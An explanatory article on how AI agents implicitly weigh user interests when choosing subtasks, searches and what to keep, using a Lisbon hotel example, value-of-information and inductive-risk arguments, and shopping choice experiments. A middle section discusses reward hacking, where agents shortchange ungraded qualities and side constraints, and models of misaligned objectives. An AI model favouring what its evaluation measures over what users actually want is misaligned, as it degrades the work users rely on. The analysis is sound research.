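# Implicit value judgments in how AI agents prioritise subtasks and filter information

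## How an agent decides what to pursue and what to drop

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that works through a task in steps, using tools such as web search, code or email. People give agents whole jobs, such as booking a hotel, comparing suppliers or gathering the research on a drug. Each job involves many small choices about which parts to pursue, which pages to open, which findings to keep and when to stop. The user's request settles some of these choices, and the agent makes the rest. Researchers have begun to ask whether agents' choices lean in consistent directions, and whether some of those leanings amount to judgments about what matters that the user never made and usually never sees.

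### The loop

*Building effective agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, distinguishes agents, which direct their own process, from workflows, in which a programmer sets the path in advance and the model fills in the steps.

Most agents can choose what to do next because they run a simple loop of reasoning, acting and observing, which goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At step $t$ the agent has a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, which contains everything it has observed ($o$) and done ($a$) so far. A policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$ gives the probability of each possible next action. *ReAct* enlarged the set of actions $A$ to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is language, so that the model could write down a thought as well as run a search. A thought joins the context and influences later thoughts and actions, but it doesn't change the outside world or return an observation.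 In the experiments, thoughts divided goals into parts, picked out the important parts of a Wikipedia page and reworded searches. People wrote between one and six worked examples for the model to continue from, but no rule for deciding which parts of a page were important. The twelve models that *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested on shopping, hotel and literature searches still ran the same kind of loop.

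A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes how, well before that limit, the model recalls any part of the text less accurately as the window fills. So an agent has to select what it carries forward. It can keep notes, replace a long working history with a shorter summary (called compaction), or send out subagents, each of which may read tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) and often returns only one or two thousand.

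Researchers study these selections by reading the trajectory, the full record of messages, tool calls and results, while users typically read only the final answer. A model acts as an agent only inside a harness, the software that passes it instructions and tools and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that any test of an agent therefore tests the model and harness together. A pattern in a trajectory may come from the model or from an engineer's decision, such as setting the search tool to return ten results.

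### A hotel for a conference

Suppose someone asks an agent to find a hotel in Lisbon for a conference, for three nights from 12 May, at under €180 a night. The request is clear by ordinary standards but, like real requests, leaves a good deal unsaid. For *HotelQuEST* (Hadad, Iskander and colleagues, 2026), 22 people wrote 214 hotel requests of the kind they would really make, then spelled out any assumptions behind them. They added such a clarification to 73.4% of the requests. One person who asked for a hotel for a solo traveller wanted somewhere affordable in a safe neighbourhood, but had mentioned neither price nor safety.

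To answer the Lisbon request, the agent has to divide the job into subtasks, put them in order, and decide how much effort to give each. It then has to word its searches, choose what to open, and keep or discard what it finds. It also has to decide whether to ask the user or make an assumption, and when to stop.

An agent asked to find a hotel for a conference might divide the task into finding the venue, listing hotels with free rooms, checking prices and reading reviews. The request doesn't specify whether to check cancellation terms too, and an agent that never creates that subtask will probably never mention them. Vague requests can cause serious problems at this stage. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a lead agent in the company's research product once gave its subagents little more than an instruction to research the semiconductor shortage. One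 explored the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

Whether an agent sorts hotels by price or by distance affects which ones it considers. The traveller set a maximum price but didn't ask for the lowest one, yet an agent that starts with the cheapest rooms and looks closely at only the first ten may never reach the €175 hotel beside the venue. Developers also make a value judgment when they decide how much effort an answer is worth. Early versions of Anthropic's system sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple query, so the engineers added a scale: one agent and three to ten tool calls for simple fact-finding, and more than ten subagents for complex research.

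When a user's request leaves the type of lodging open, an agent that searches for "business hotel Lisbon" will see few guesthouses. Agents tend to add such narrowing guesses to their searches. Anthropic found that they default to long, specific queries that return few results, and had to instruct them to start with broad ones. A poor search can make the whole task fail. Yao and colleagues examined a sample of ReAct's failures on a question-answering test and attributed 23% of them to searches that returned nothing useful.

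Once it has search results, the agent chooses which to open, and the user hasn't specified whether to trust a booking site, the hotel's own page, or past guests. This choice can rule out most of the options. The agents in HotelQuEST could search a collection of 963,028 hotel descriptions, a collection of guest reviews, or the web. The reviews covered only 106,239 hotels, so an agent that relied on them alone would have dropped about nine hotels in ten without reading anything about them. The reason to open another page would be what decision theorists call the value of information, which is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if one learns a fact first.

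Suppose one review of an otherwise suitable hotel complains that the bar downstairs plays music until 3 a.m. The traveller also did not specify whether they mind noise. After each tool call, the agents that Hadad and colleagues built extracted only the information relevant to the request and stored it in a notes field, so that the model did not have to process long pages again at every later step. If such an agent leaves the complaint out of its notes, it cannot consider the noise when it compares hotels at the end, and the final answer will not show that this relevance filtering removed anything.

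The agent could also ask the user, for example, whether the €180 includes city tax. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an everyday example in *AGENTHABIT* of how models differ here. When a parent wanted to limit a child's tablet use automatically, Claude asked which device it was, while GPT gave instructions for several devices without asking. Either response may suit the parent, depending on how much of a hurry they are in. Making an assumption without telling the user is riskier. They point out that a traveller who relies on public transport might book a room based on a plan and only then discover that the plan assumed a car.

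Finally, the agent must decide when to stop, since the request doesn't specify how good the answer has to be. Hadad and colleagues found that agents often kept searching after they had enough evidence, and repeated nearly identical searches. When they capped the number of tool calls for one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raising the cap improved accuracy at first, but accuracy then levelled off while the cost kept climbing. That model scored 4.22 out of 5 for accuracy, at about $96 for the whole set of requests. Choosing the best-suited system for each request in hindsight, from options as simple as keyword search, would have scored 4.23 for $1. Stopping early saves money but biases the answer towards whatever the search engine ranked first.

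### Value judgments and their look-alikes

An implicit value judgment is a systematic choice, on a matter the request leaves open, that favours one thing people care about over another. An agent that reliably sends conference-goers to cheaper hotels further out, when they have set only a maximum price, favours saving money over saving time. Reliably writing dates with the month first is also a systematic choice, but it makes little difference to anything people care about. Source preference, which means favouring items from one site, publisher or service over equally suitable items from another, is a less clear case. It is a value judgment to the extent that the choice of source affects something people care about, such as which businesses get customers or how wide a range of hotels the traveller sees.

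Three other things can produce the same behaviour.

Chance partly determines what an agent pursues. A model draws each next word from a range of likely ones, so the same agent can take different routes on the same request. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that required combining facts from several passages. Ten runs on the same question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, tested six models repeatedly on office tasks such as scheduling meetings and searching email. The models mostly called the same tools in the same order across runs (a similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical), but details such as the search terms varied more (0.69). When two runs diverged, 60% of the time they first did so within the first two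 steps, early enough to affect the rest of the run. A single run, such as one booking through a particular site, is therefore weak evidence of what an agent favours.

The noise is worst on ambiguous tasks, where value judgments can most affect what an agent does. In Yagubyan's study, agreement on details fell from 0.72 for well-specified tasks to 0.52 for ambiguous ones. Only four of the 19 tasks were ambiguous, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but experiments on open-ended requests will probably need many runs.

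Repetition does not show that a choice reflects a value judgment either, because agents can repeat mistakes. On 5.5% to 10% of questions, depending on the model, Mehta found that agents took only one or two routes across all ten runs and mostly reached a wrong answer. (A recheck of the hardest questions found that about 30% of these apparent errors were right answers that the automatic marking had missed.) Anthropic's testers found that early research agents consistently chose content farms, sites that mass-produce text to rank well in search engines, over academic papers and other authoritative pages lower in the results. The request had left the choice of sources open, but the habit looks like a lack of skill because no user would prefer content farms. Guidance on source quality in the agents' instructions helped correct it. One test for any such pattern is whether a sensible user could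 have wanted it, as plenty of travellers would want a hotel that is a longer walk away but €60 a night cheaper, and none would want one that has closed down.

Sound inference is much harder to separate out. A well-known booking site may be more reliable, with fewer listings for rooms that don't exist and better refunds, so an agent that favours it may be serving the traveller well. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, attached different journal names to papers with equivalent content and had models choose between them. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers and 19% of the time for computer vision papers. Knowledge of what the journal is good at explains this difference better than a simple preference for a famous name.

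Economists have long drawn a comparable distinction between two kinds of discrimination, which *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) reviews. In taste-based discrimination, which Gary Becker modelled in 1957, employers dislike hiring Black workers who are exactly as productive as white ones. In statistical discrimination, employers use group identity to guess at productivity they cannot observe directly, so two people with the same visible record receive different wages. An agent choosing between two hotel listings with the same facts on different sites is in a closely parallel position. It may simply favour one site, or it may be using the site to guess at what the listings leave out. The guess is only as sound as the facts behind it, and even when it is sound, a good hotel on the poorly regarded site loses a booking.

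To tell these apart, it helps to test whether the agent's choices still lean one way when the options serve the user's stated aim equally well. Counting how often an agent picks a site is not enough, because the site's hotels may be better or may sit higher on the page. In their study of source preference, Song and colleagues therefore paired items from different sources that met exactly the same requirements. They showed the agent each list of results repeatedly, rotating it until every item had appeared once in every position. In the Lisbon case, a pair would be two hotels with free rooms on the right nights, both under €180 and near the venue, one listed on Booking.com and the other on Expedia. Repeating such comparisons many times makes chance an unlikely explanation for a consistent preference. Using equally suitable options also rules out most blunders, since neither choice is a mistake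 by the traveller's own standard.

Comparing matched items only partly rules out inference as the source of an agent's preference. Song and colleagues had a second language model judge fitness from the title and text of each result, without site names, so it could match hotels only on what was written there. An agent that still prefers one site may be relying on a belief about refunds. One way to check is to supply the missing facts and see whether the preference weakens. It did when Song and colleagues tried this, which suggests that the agent had been relying on preconceptions about the sites where facts were missing. The test is also harder to apply to order, effort and stopping, where there is often no pair of matched items and the experimenter has to construct two courses of action that would serve the user equally well.

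An agent's "preference" for a site or kind of task is a stable disposition to choose it, and does not imply that the agent has feelings. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) uses the word this way to avoid the question of whether AI systems are conscious or feel pleasure. The paper also separates stated preferences, which a model reports when asked, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from its choices and which can differ from the stated ones.

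Several kinds of research bear on these dispositions. Philosophers and decision theorists debate whether anyone can pick out relevant facts without some view of what matters. Experimenters give agents controlled choices, audit complete searches and compare agents' selections with people's. Other researchers study what agents keep when they summarise their own work, how they divide limited effort, and which task or goal they choose when they cannot have both. Behaviour profiles compare agents' habits with their self-descriptions, and further experiments test ways to reveal and change those habits.

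## The theoretical case that relevance depends on values

Relevance is not a property of information itself, like its length or date, so an agent that filters what it reads has to judge what matters to someone. Decision theorists measure a fact's worth by the choices it could improve, so its worth depends on what the chooser wants. Philosophers of science have argued that how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Economists have shown that people judged by an incomplete measure of their work tend to neglect what it leaves out, which suggests that some of an agent's habits might have a similar cause.

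### What a fact is worth

Suppose someone must choose an act $a$, and the utility $U(a,s)$, a number for how good the result would be, depends on an unknown state of the world $s$. Learning a fact $F$ is then worth

$$\mathrm{VoI}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\Big[\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[U(a,s)\mid F=f]\Big] - \max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[U(a,s)].$$

The last term is the expected utility of the best act now. The term before it is the expected utility of the best act after learning the fact, averaged over the possible answers $f$. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces this definition to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and contrasts it with a later one, the most one should pay to learn the fact. *Value of Information* (2026) turns the formula into a rule that an agent should question its user only if the expected value of the answer exceeds the cost of asking.

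Suppose an agent must choose between two phones for a buyer. Phone B is worth 8 to the buyer. Phone A is worth 10, minus the loss from any defects. Phone A may have a weak battery, and its seller may share customer data, each with an independent probability of 0.3. User X, who travels a lot, would lose 5 from a weak battery and 1 from data sharing. User Y, who works beside a charger and values privacy, would lose 1 from a weak battery and 5 from data sharing.

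With no further checks, the agent should buy A for X, because A is worth $10 - 0.3\times5 - 0.3\times1 = 8.2$ on average. If the agent checks the battery and finds it weak, A falls to 4.7 and the agent should switch to B, which is worth 8. If the battery is fine, A rises to 9.7. The average result is $0.3\times8 + 0.7\times9.7 = 9.19$, so the battery check is worth 0.99. Checking the seller's use of data could also change the choice, but a bad result would only move X from a phone worth 7.5 to one worth 8, so that check is worth $0.3\times0.5 = 0.15$.

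For Y the two figures are reversed. If each check takes time and money worth 0.2, the agent should check only the battery for X and only the data policy for Y. So the two facts rank differently in relevance for X and Y, even if the phones, the probabilities and the wording of the request are identical.

Even for one user, the ranking depends on what the agent already knows. Once it has checked the battery, the data check is worth nothing to X, because a phone with a good battery is worth at least 9 whether or not the seller shares data, and a phone with a bad battery is worth less than B either way.

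If an agent tries to avoid value judgments by ranking facts only by how much uncertainty they remove, it can put facts users don't care about ahead of ones they do. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) still takes the user into account, because it scores a question by how far the answer shifts the agent's beliefs towards the user's true goal. If an agent applied a similar measure to facts about phones instead, the battery and the data policy would tie at 0.88 bits each. Both would rank below the colour of the box, which would remove a full bit of uncertainty if black and white were equally likely, so the agent would look into the box colour first.

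A more promising answer is to ask the user. Suppose the agent has time for one check and thinks its user is equally likely to be X or Y. Whichever check it picks, the user ends up with 8.77 on average. If it first asks which defect would be worse, it can always pick the right check and the average rises to 9.19, so the question is worth up to 0.42. But the agent will think of the question only if it already suspects that data sharing matters to somebody, and it has to weigh the 0.42 against the nuisance of an interruption, which bothers some people more than others. Benchmarks can avoid these difficulties. In *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a solver computes exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision, because the benchmark's designers have turned the decision into an optimisation problem, which real users seldom do.

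The agent might also act first and let the user correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes expected corrections in the value of acting, so that an agent can compare that value with the value of asking. Corrections work well for a wrong colour or date but badly for filtering, because a user who never hears about the data policy has no reason to complain that the agent didn't check it.

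The formula also defines relevance more narrowly than most people do. If phone B were worth only 3, neither check would have any value for X, because A would be worth at least 4 even with both defects. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes the general point that an answer has no positive value as information if it doesn't change the agent's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its later actions. Yet many buyers would want to know that a shop is selling their data even if they'd buy the phone anyway. The definition could include warnings and understanding, but someone would then have to decide how much those are worth too.

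If Y has written "privacy matters most to me", the agent can use Y's weights instead of supplying values of its own. The question of implicit value judgments arises only where the request does not specify the weights.

### When to throw something away

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgments even when only deciding what is true. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* adapts Rudner's example: engineers should be much surer that a seat-belt buckle is sound than that a trouser-belt buckle is.

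*Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca, 2021) traces the later development of this idea. Carl Hempel introduced the term "inductive risk" in 1965 for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. In 2000, Heather Douglas extended the argument from final conclusions to the decisions scientists make along the way, such as which data, methods and interpretations to accept. Her extension matters for agents because they discard most of what they find long before they reach a conclusion.

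The argument yields a rule for when an agent should drop an item. Let $p$ be the probability that the item will matter, $C_1$ the cost of keeping an item that turns out to be useless, and $C_2$ the cost of losing one that would have been useful. Keeping it has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_1$, and dropping it has an expected cost of $pC_2$. Dropping is cheaper when

$$pC_2 < (1-p)C_1, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < \frac{C_1}{C_1+C_2}.$$

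Suppose an agent is deciding whether to keep a guest's complaint about the bar below the Lisbon hotel, and the probability that the traveller minds noise is 0.3. If dropping a useful warning is nine times as bad as keeping a useless one, the agent should keep any warning with more than a 0.1 probability of being useful. It should therefore keep the complaint, for an expected loss of 0.7 rather than 2.7. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and the agent should drop the complaint, for an expected loss of 0.3 rather than 0.7. Two agents could agree on every fact about the hotel and on how likely the traveller is to mind noise, and still take different notes because they weigh the two mistakes differently.

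The rule can describe an agent's behaviour even if the agent never does this calculation. An agent that reliably drops items with a 0.3 chance of mattering behaves as though dropping a useful item were less than about 2.3 times as bad as keeping a useless one.

Weighting all errors equally is a choice, even though it may look neutral. Karaca explains that when engineers train a program to sort cases into two groups and count every error alike, the program maximises its share of right answers, which can be a bad goal. If one patient in a hundred has cancer, a program that calls everybody healthy is right 99% of the time. Missing a cancer delays treatment and may kill the patient, whereas a false alarm leads to more tests, so the designers should weight the two errors differently. Karaca's other example is a bank predicting which borrowers will repay. A cautious bank and an adventurous one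 would weigh a bad loan against a lost customer differently, and would get different models from the same records. Johnson similarly compares two uses of a program that recognises human shapes. An accuracy of 75% would be good enough to switch on office lights but far too low for a self-driving car.

The threshold can also move during a task. $C_1$ includes the space an item takes up in the context window, and clutter does more harm as the window fills. If $C_1$ rises from 1 to 5 while $C_2$ stays at 9, the threshold rises from 0.1 to about 0.36, and the agent should drop a complaint that it would have kept at the start. This may be a sensible way to manage limited space, but it means that whether the agent keeps a finding depends on when it happened to come across it.

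Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decision to the people who have to act. Karaca retells Jeffrey's example of a polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A doctor about to inoculate a child and a vet about to inoculate a monkey can start from the same probability and apply different standards.

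Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that settling on a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is right. Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of confidence isn't an act of acceptance. Opponents respond that real scientists are too unlike ideal reasoners for this answer to help. Johnson concedes that a machine-learning program might come closer to the ideal than a scientist does.

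Whether or not Jeffrey is right about science, his proposal would only partly free an agent from making value judgments. An agent could hand over everything it found with a probability attached to each item, but people use agents largely to avoid reading everything. It could list the main things it left out, which would give the user some say but take some of their attention. The user would still get no probability for anything missing from that list, and so couldn't apply their own standard to it.

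### Assumptions that are only beliefs

Any body of data fits indefinitely many hypotheses, so drawing a conclusion from it requires further assumptions. Johnson, building on the work of fellow philosopher Helen Longino, argues that nobody can cleanly separate the assumptions that serve truth from those that carry social values. Even a preference for simple theories can do both. For example, the trials for Ambien, a sleeping pill that US regulators approved in 1992, did not account for average differences in metabolism between men and women. About twenty years later, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice the appropriate dose, which left many women unfit to drive the next morning. Johnson blames a preference for simple theories in a setting where men were already treated as the standard case. One could also call this a failure of relevance filtering, because the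 researchers left out a variable that strongly affected the right dose for women.

Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, considers some of these arguments "too quick". An assumption that closes the gap between evidence and conclusion may be an ordinary belief about the world that requires no ethical or political preference. For example, a chemist who believes that each crystalline substance has a single characteristic form can see one sample of a salt form crystals of a certain shape and infer that other samples will do the same.

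General learning methods can also be supported by reasons that concern only truth. One basic way to train a classifier is to choose, from a set of candidate rules, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. Theorists have proved that with enough examples this method will probably choose a rule close to the best in the set, if the set is not too complex and new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Sterkenburg also discusses a 1989 program for reading handwritten zip codes. Its designers built in what they knew about images, for instance that a feature worth detecting in one part of a picture is probably worth detecting elsewhere.

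An agent that opens the railway's own timetable before a travel blog is relying on the belief that the railway has accurate information about its train times.

Sterkenburg nevertheless accepts that considerations other than the pursuit of truth inevitably enter the design of real systems. Designers choose measures of error partly because they are easy to compute, and settle for approximate solutions because exact ones are infeasible. Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience belongs in the same category as social and ethical values. Because the reply does not discuss inductive risk, which Sterkenburg notes philosophers generally regard as the strongest argument of this kind, it leaves the rule for dropping items unchallenged.

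The debate is also difficult to apply to agents. Sterkenburg places the values in engineers' choices and doubts that it means much to speak of the algorithm's own values. Justin Biddle, whose account Sterkenburg summarises, likewise finds that people make value-laden decisions at all six stages of building a system that predicts reoffending, from framing the problem to deciding how open to be about the result. But no engineer at an AI company decided what an agent should do with a complaint about a bar in Lisbon. Engineers chose training data, rewards and instructions, and that process produced a disposition to keep or drop such complaints.

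Sterkenburg uses the philosopher Zina Ward's distinction between three ways a value can relate to a choice. It may be somebody's actual reason for the choice, a reason that would justify it, or something the choice affects. Every filter affects things that people value, so saying that a filter involves values in the third sense is true but uninformative. The argument from inductive risk needs only the second sense, so it doesn't depend on the hard question of whether an agent has reasons of its own. Anyone defending a threshold of 0.1 against one of 0.5 has to say how bad each mistake would be, and they can't learn that from more research on hotels unless they also find out what the traveller cares about.

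### Effort goes where the measurement is

The arguments so far show that a filter must have weights, but not what those weights will be. Economists who study incentives do offer a prediction. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered employers who want several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One of their examples was the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and give up on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

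In their model, a worker divides effort $t = (t_1,\dots,t_n)$ among tasks at a personal cost $C(t)$. The employer gains $B(t)$ but sees only noisy signals of the effort, and pays a wage that rises linearly with those signals. The worker dislikes risk and the employer is indifferent to it. For their results on attention, Holmstrom and Milgrom also assumed that the cost depends only on total effort, so shifting effort between tasks doesn't change it, and that the worker will willingly do some work for no extra pay.

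They applied this to a builder renovating a house. Nobody can measure the builder's care and courtesy, but the job is worth nothing without them. Finishing on time is also valuable, and it can be measured. Any bonus for speed, however small, then leads the builder to put all their effort into speed, because care takes as much effort and earns no bonus. The best contract pays a fixed wage. The builder still works for as long as the work is agreeable and doesn't mind how the hours are divided between speed and care, so the owner can ask for care.

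The result is this stark only because the tasks compete. As *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains, two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other more costly, and complements if it makes it cheaper. When the worker is indifferent to risk and spends some effort on both of two tasks, of which the employer can measure only the first, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best rate of reward on the measured task reduces to

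$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on each task. $C_{12}$ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and $C_{22}$ is how much effort on the unmeasured task raises the cost of further effort on that same task. If the tasks are substitutes, $C_{12}$ is positive and the employer should reward the measured task at less than its full value. If they are complements, $C_{12}$ is negative and rewarding the measured task also encourages effort on the other. An AI agent's subtasks can be substitutes or complements. Searching for cheaper rooms uses a tool call that could have been used to check cancellation terms, while visiting the hotel's own page may provide both the price and the terms.

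A language model draws no wage, so the comparison needs some defence. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) points out that designers of AI systems, like people drafting contracts, have to translate what they want into something they can actually implement, and that something gets lost. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, put Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument into this setting. They assume that a task has $N$ qualities, that the evaluation covers only $K$ of them, that training does influence the system, and that the system has limited effort to spend. If $w_i$ is the weight that quality $i$ deserves and $r_i$ the weight that the evaluation gives it, the system behaves as if its own weights were

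$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases}\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{for qualities the evaluation covers,}\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{for the rest.}\end{cases}$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation drives the system's behaviour, rather than what its designers really wanted. Wang and Huang proved that qualities the evaluation doesn't cover never receive more effort than they should, and receive less whenever every quality would get at least some effort.

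For example, suppose a low price and fair cancellation terms deserve equal weight, but an evaluation checks only the price. With $r = w = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the system's weights are 1 for price and 0.5 for terms. If results grow with the square root of effort, the system will put 80% of its effort into price and 20% into terms, although an even split would be best.

Wang and Huang's result, which they present as inevitable, holds only if the evaluation leaves some qualities out entirely. A single overall grade that weighed everything as the user would could not distort anything, even though it has fewer dimensions than the task. In practice nobody knows how to give such a grade, so distortion remains likely. Their further theorem, that evaluations cover a vanishing share of what matters as agents gain more tools, is less certain. It assumes that each tool adds at least one quality to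 check, that a fixed fraction of all pairs of tools adds another, and that spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. If half of all pairs interact, ten tools bring at least 33 qualities and twenty bring at least 115. But a single question, such as whether travellers liked the hotel, may test dozens of those combinations at once.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, reach a harsher conclusion from stronger assumptions. In their model, a person wants more of each of $L$ attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that includes only $J < L$ of them. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually requires reducing another. The machine maximises its objective without regard to anything else the person wants. If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value.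 If one were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly to gain more of an attribute in the objective, so the process would not yet have converged.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that ranks posts. Its designers care equally about advertising income, worthwhile engagement, variety and the health of the community. The squares of the four scores can add up to no more than 100, so the highest possible total is 20, with 5 on each. If scores can't go below zero and the machine's objective includes only income and engagement, it will raise those two to about 7.1 each and reduce the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. They also worked out when such a machine makes people worse off without limit. Roughly, going too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and some attribute left out of the objective must be able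 to fall far enough.

An agent looking for a hotel is nowhere near that limit. It runs only a modest number of searches, and its underlying model has learned from a vast amount of human writing that guests want to sleep well. It probably gives unmentioned things too little weight in some cases and too much in others, which Wang and Huang's model covers and this one does not. The incentive argument does yield some testable predictions. Where evaluations score only the finished product, agents should tend to lose side constraints, which are instructions about how to work or what not to do, and to put less effort into ungraded parts of a task.

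Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that two changes to their model help. First, if the machine leaves every unmentioned attribute as it found it, progress on a suitably chosen objective is progress for the person. This would suit an agent rebooking an existing trip, where it can preserve the known district and cancellation terms, but a first booking offers nothing to hold constant. Second, the person can keep revising the objective to cover whatever they care about most at that moment. This works only if the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the person to keep up. An agent that reports back only when it has finished gives its user no chance to make these revisions.

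### From needing weights to knowing them

There is a good theoretical case that an agent with limited time and space must, in effect, weigh some things against others, but theory cannot identify a particular agent's weights. Suppose an agent always checks a phone's battery before the seller's data policy. It may assume that every user cares more about the battery. But an agent that considers the two defects equally bad, at 3 points each, will check in the same order if it believes that weak batteries are more common than bad data policies, with a probability of 0.5 against 0.1. The battery check is then worth 0.65 points and the data check 0.25. The agent's threshold for dropping items is also ambiguous. If it ignores a complaint about noise from a bar, it may give little weight to lost sleep, or it may think that the bar has probably closed.

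The arguments also give no reason to think a given weighting is bad. A cost ratio of 1:9 seems reasonable for someone checking a drug's side effects, but it would give someone choosing a place for lunch far too many warnings about things like parking. Criticising an agent's weights requires a standard, such as the user's own priorities. To find out what the weights are, researchers have to hold constant what the agent knows and expects, vary what is at stake, and see whether its choices change.

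## Choice experiments with controlled options

A researcher can measure how much weight an agent gives a feature by offering the agent a fixed set of options, varying that feature at random, and recording how the agent's choices change. Suppose an agent must choose between two hotels near the conference venue in Lisbon, and a coin toss before each trial decides which one has a "guest favourite" badge. If the agent picks the badged hotel in 70% of a long run of trials, the badge must be responsible, because chance alone decided which hotel had it.

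Assigning the badge by coin toss shows what changed the agent's choice, but not whether the agent reasoned soundly. Judging that also requires considering what a sensible traveller could have inferred from the badge.

### From choices to weights

Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to run trials of this kind. The agent saw eight products of one type, such as toothpaste, and had to buy one. Between trials the researchers shuffled the products' positions, varied their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and randomly added tags that marked a product as sponsored, as scarce or as the shop's "overall pick". They then fitted a conditional logit model, a standard tool in economics, which gives each product $j$ a score $V_j$:

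$$V_j = \beta_{\text{pos}}+\beta_{\text{tag}}+\beta_p\ln(\text{price}_j)+\beta_r\,\text{rating}_j+\beta_n\ln(\text{reviews}_j)+\theta_j, \qquad P(j)=\frac{e^{V_j}}{\sum_k e^{V_k}}.$$

Here $P(j)$ is the probability that the agent buys product $j$. Each $\beta$ is a weight, and $\theta_j$ covers whatever stays the same about the product, such as its brand.

For Claude Sonnet 4, the "overall pick" tag added 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the odds of a purchase by $e^{1.06}$, or about 2.9. The tag would raise a product's chance of being bought from 10% to 24.3%, for example. The size of the weight on price was 1.62, so a product with the tag could cost $e^{1.06/1.62}$, or about 1.92, times as much and be as likely to sell as it was without the tag. The same calculation works for the other features and models.

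| Change to one product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of purchase, starting from 10%** | | | |
| Sponsored tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| **Price rise that would cancel the gain** | | | |
| "Overall pick" tag | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 35% | 67% | 28% |
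| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |
| Move from second row to first | about 100% | about 100% | 17% |

Prices are useful here because the share of trials an option wins can hide large differences. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed models two matched products, added a sentence to one description, and raised that product's price in steps. They defined the sentence's price-equivalent as the smallest premium $g$ at which the product's share of choices, $S(g)$, falls to one half:

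$$\mathrm{PE}=\inf\{g : S(g)\le \tfrac12\}.$$

At equal prices, GPT-4o almost always chose a product described as a best-seller with over 10,000 customers, and it did the same for a product whose description had one extra neutral sentence. The neutral sentence lost its advantage when the product cost about 2% more, while the best-seller claim kept its advantage up to a premium of about 13%. Testing only at equal prices would have made the two sentences appear equally effective.

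Price-equivalents can make a model seem easy to persuade just because it responds weakly to price. If a sentence adds $c$ to a product's score and each percentage point on the price subtracts $b$, the price-equivalent is $c/b$, which grows as $b$ shrinks. For headphones, a recommendation from audio experts had a price-equivalent of 19.8% for GPT-4o and 1.6% for a Claude Sonnet model. Buecheler and colleagues attribute Claude's low figure to a strong response to price, because the recommendation did make Claude more likely to choose the headphones when prices were equal.

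### Where an option appears

All of these shopping experiments have to account for the effect of a product's position on the model's choice. In the main trials by Buecheler and colleagues, GPT-4o chose the first product 56.3% of the time, and about 65% of the time when the added sentence had little effect. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, chose it in about 97% of trials. If researchers put each product first equally often, a model that always chooses the first one will choose each product exactly half the time and appear indifferent between them, despite its strong bias toward the first position.

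The effect of viewing order varies between models, sometimes in direction. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models shop with two product pages open in separate browser tabs. Viewing a product first made GPT-4.1 Nano 89 percentage points more likely to choose it and Claude 3.5 Haiku 35 points less likely. When the two products had equal ratings, most models tended to choose the one they saw second, but GPT-5 showed no significant preference based on order.

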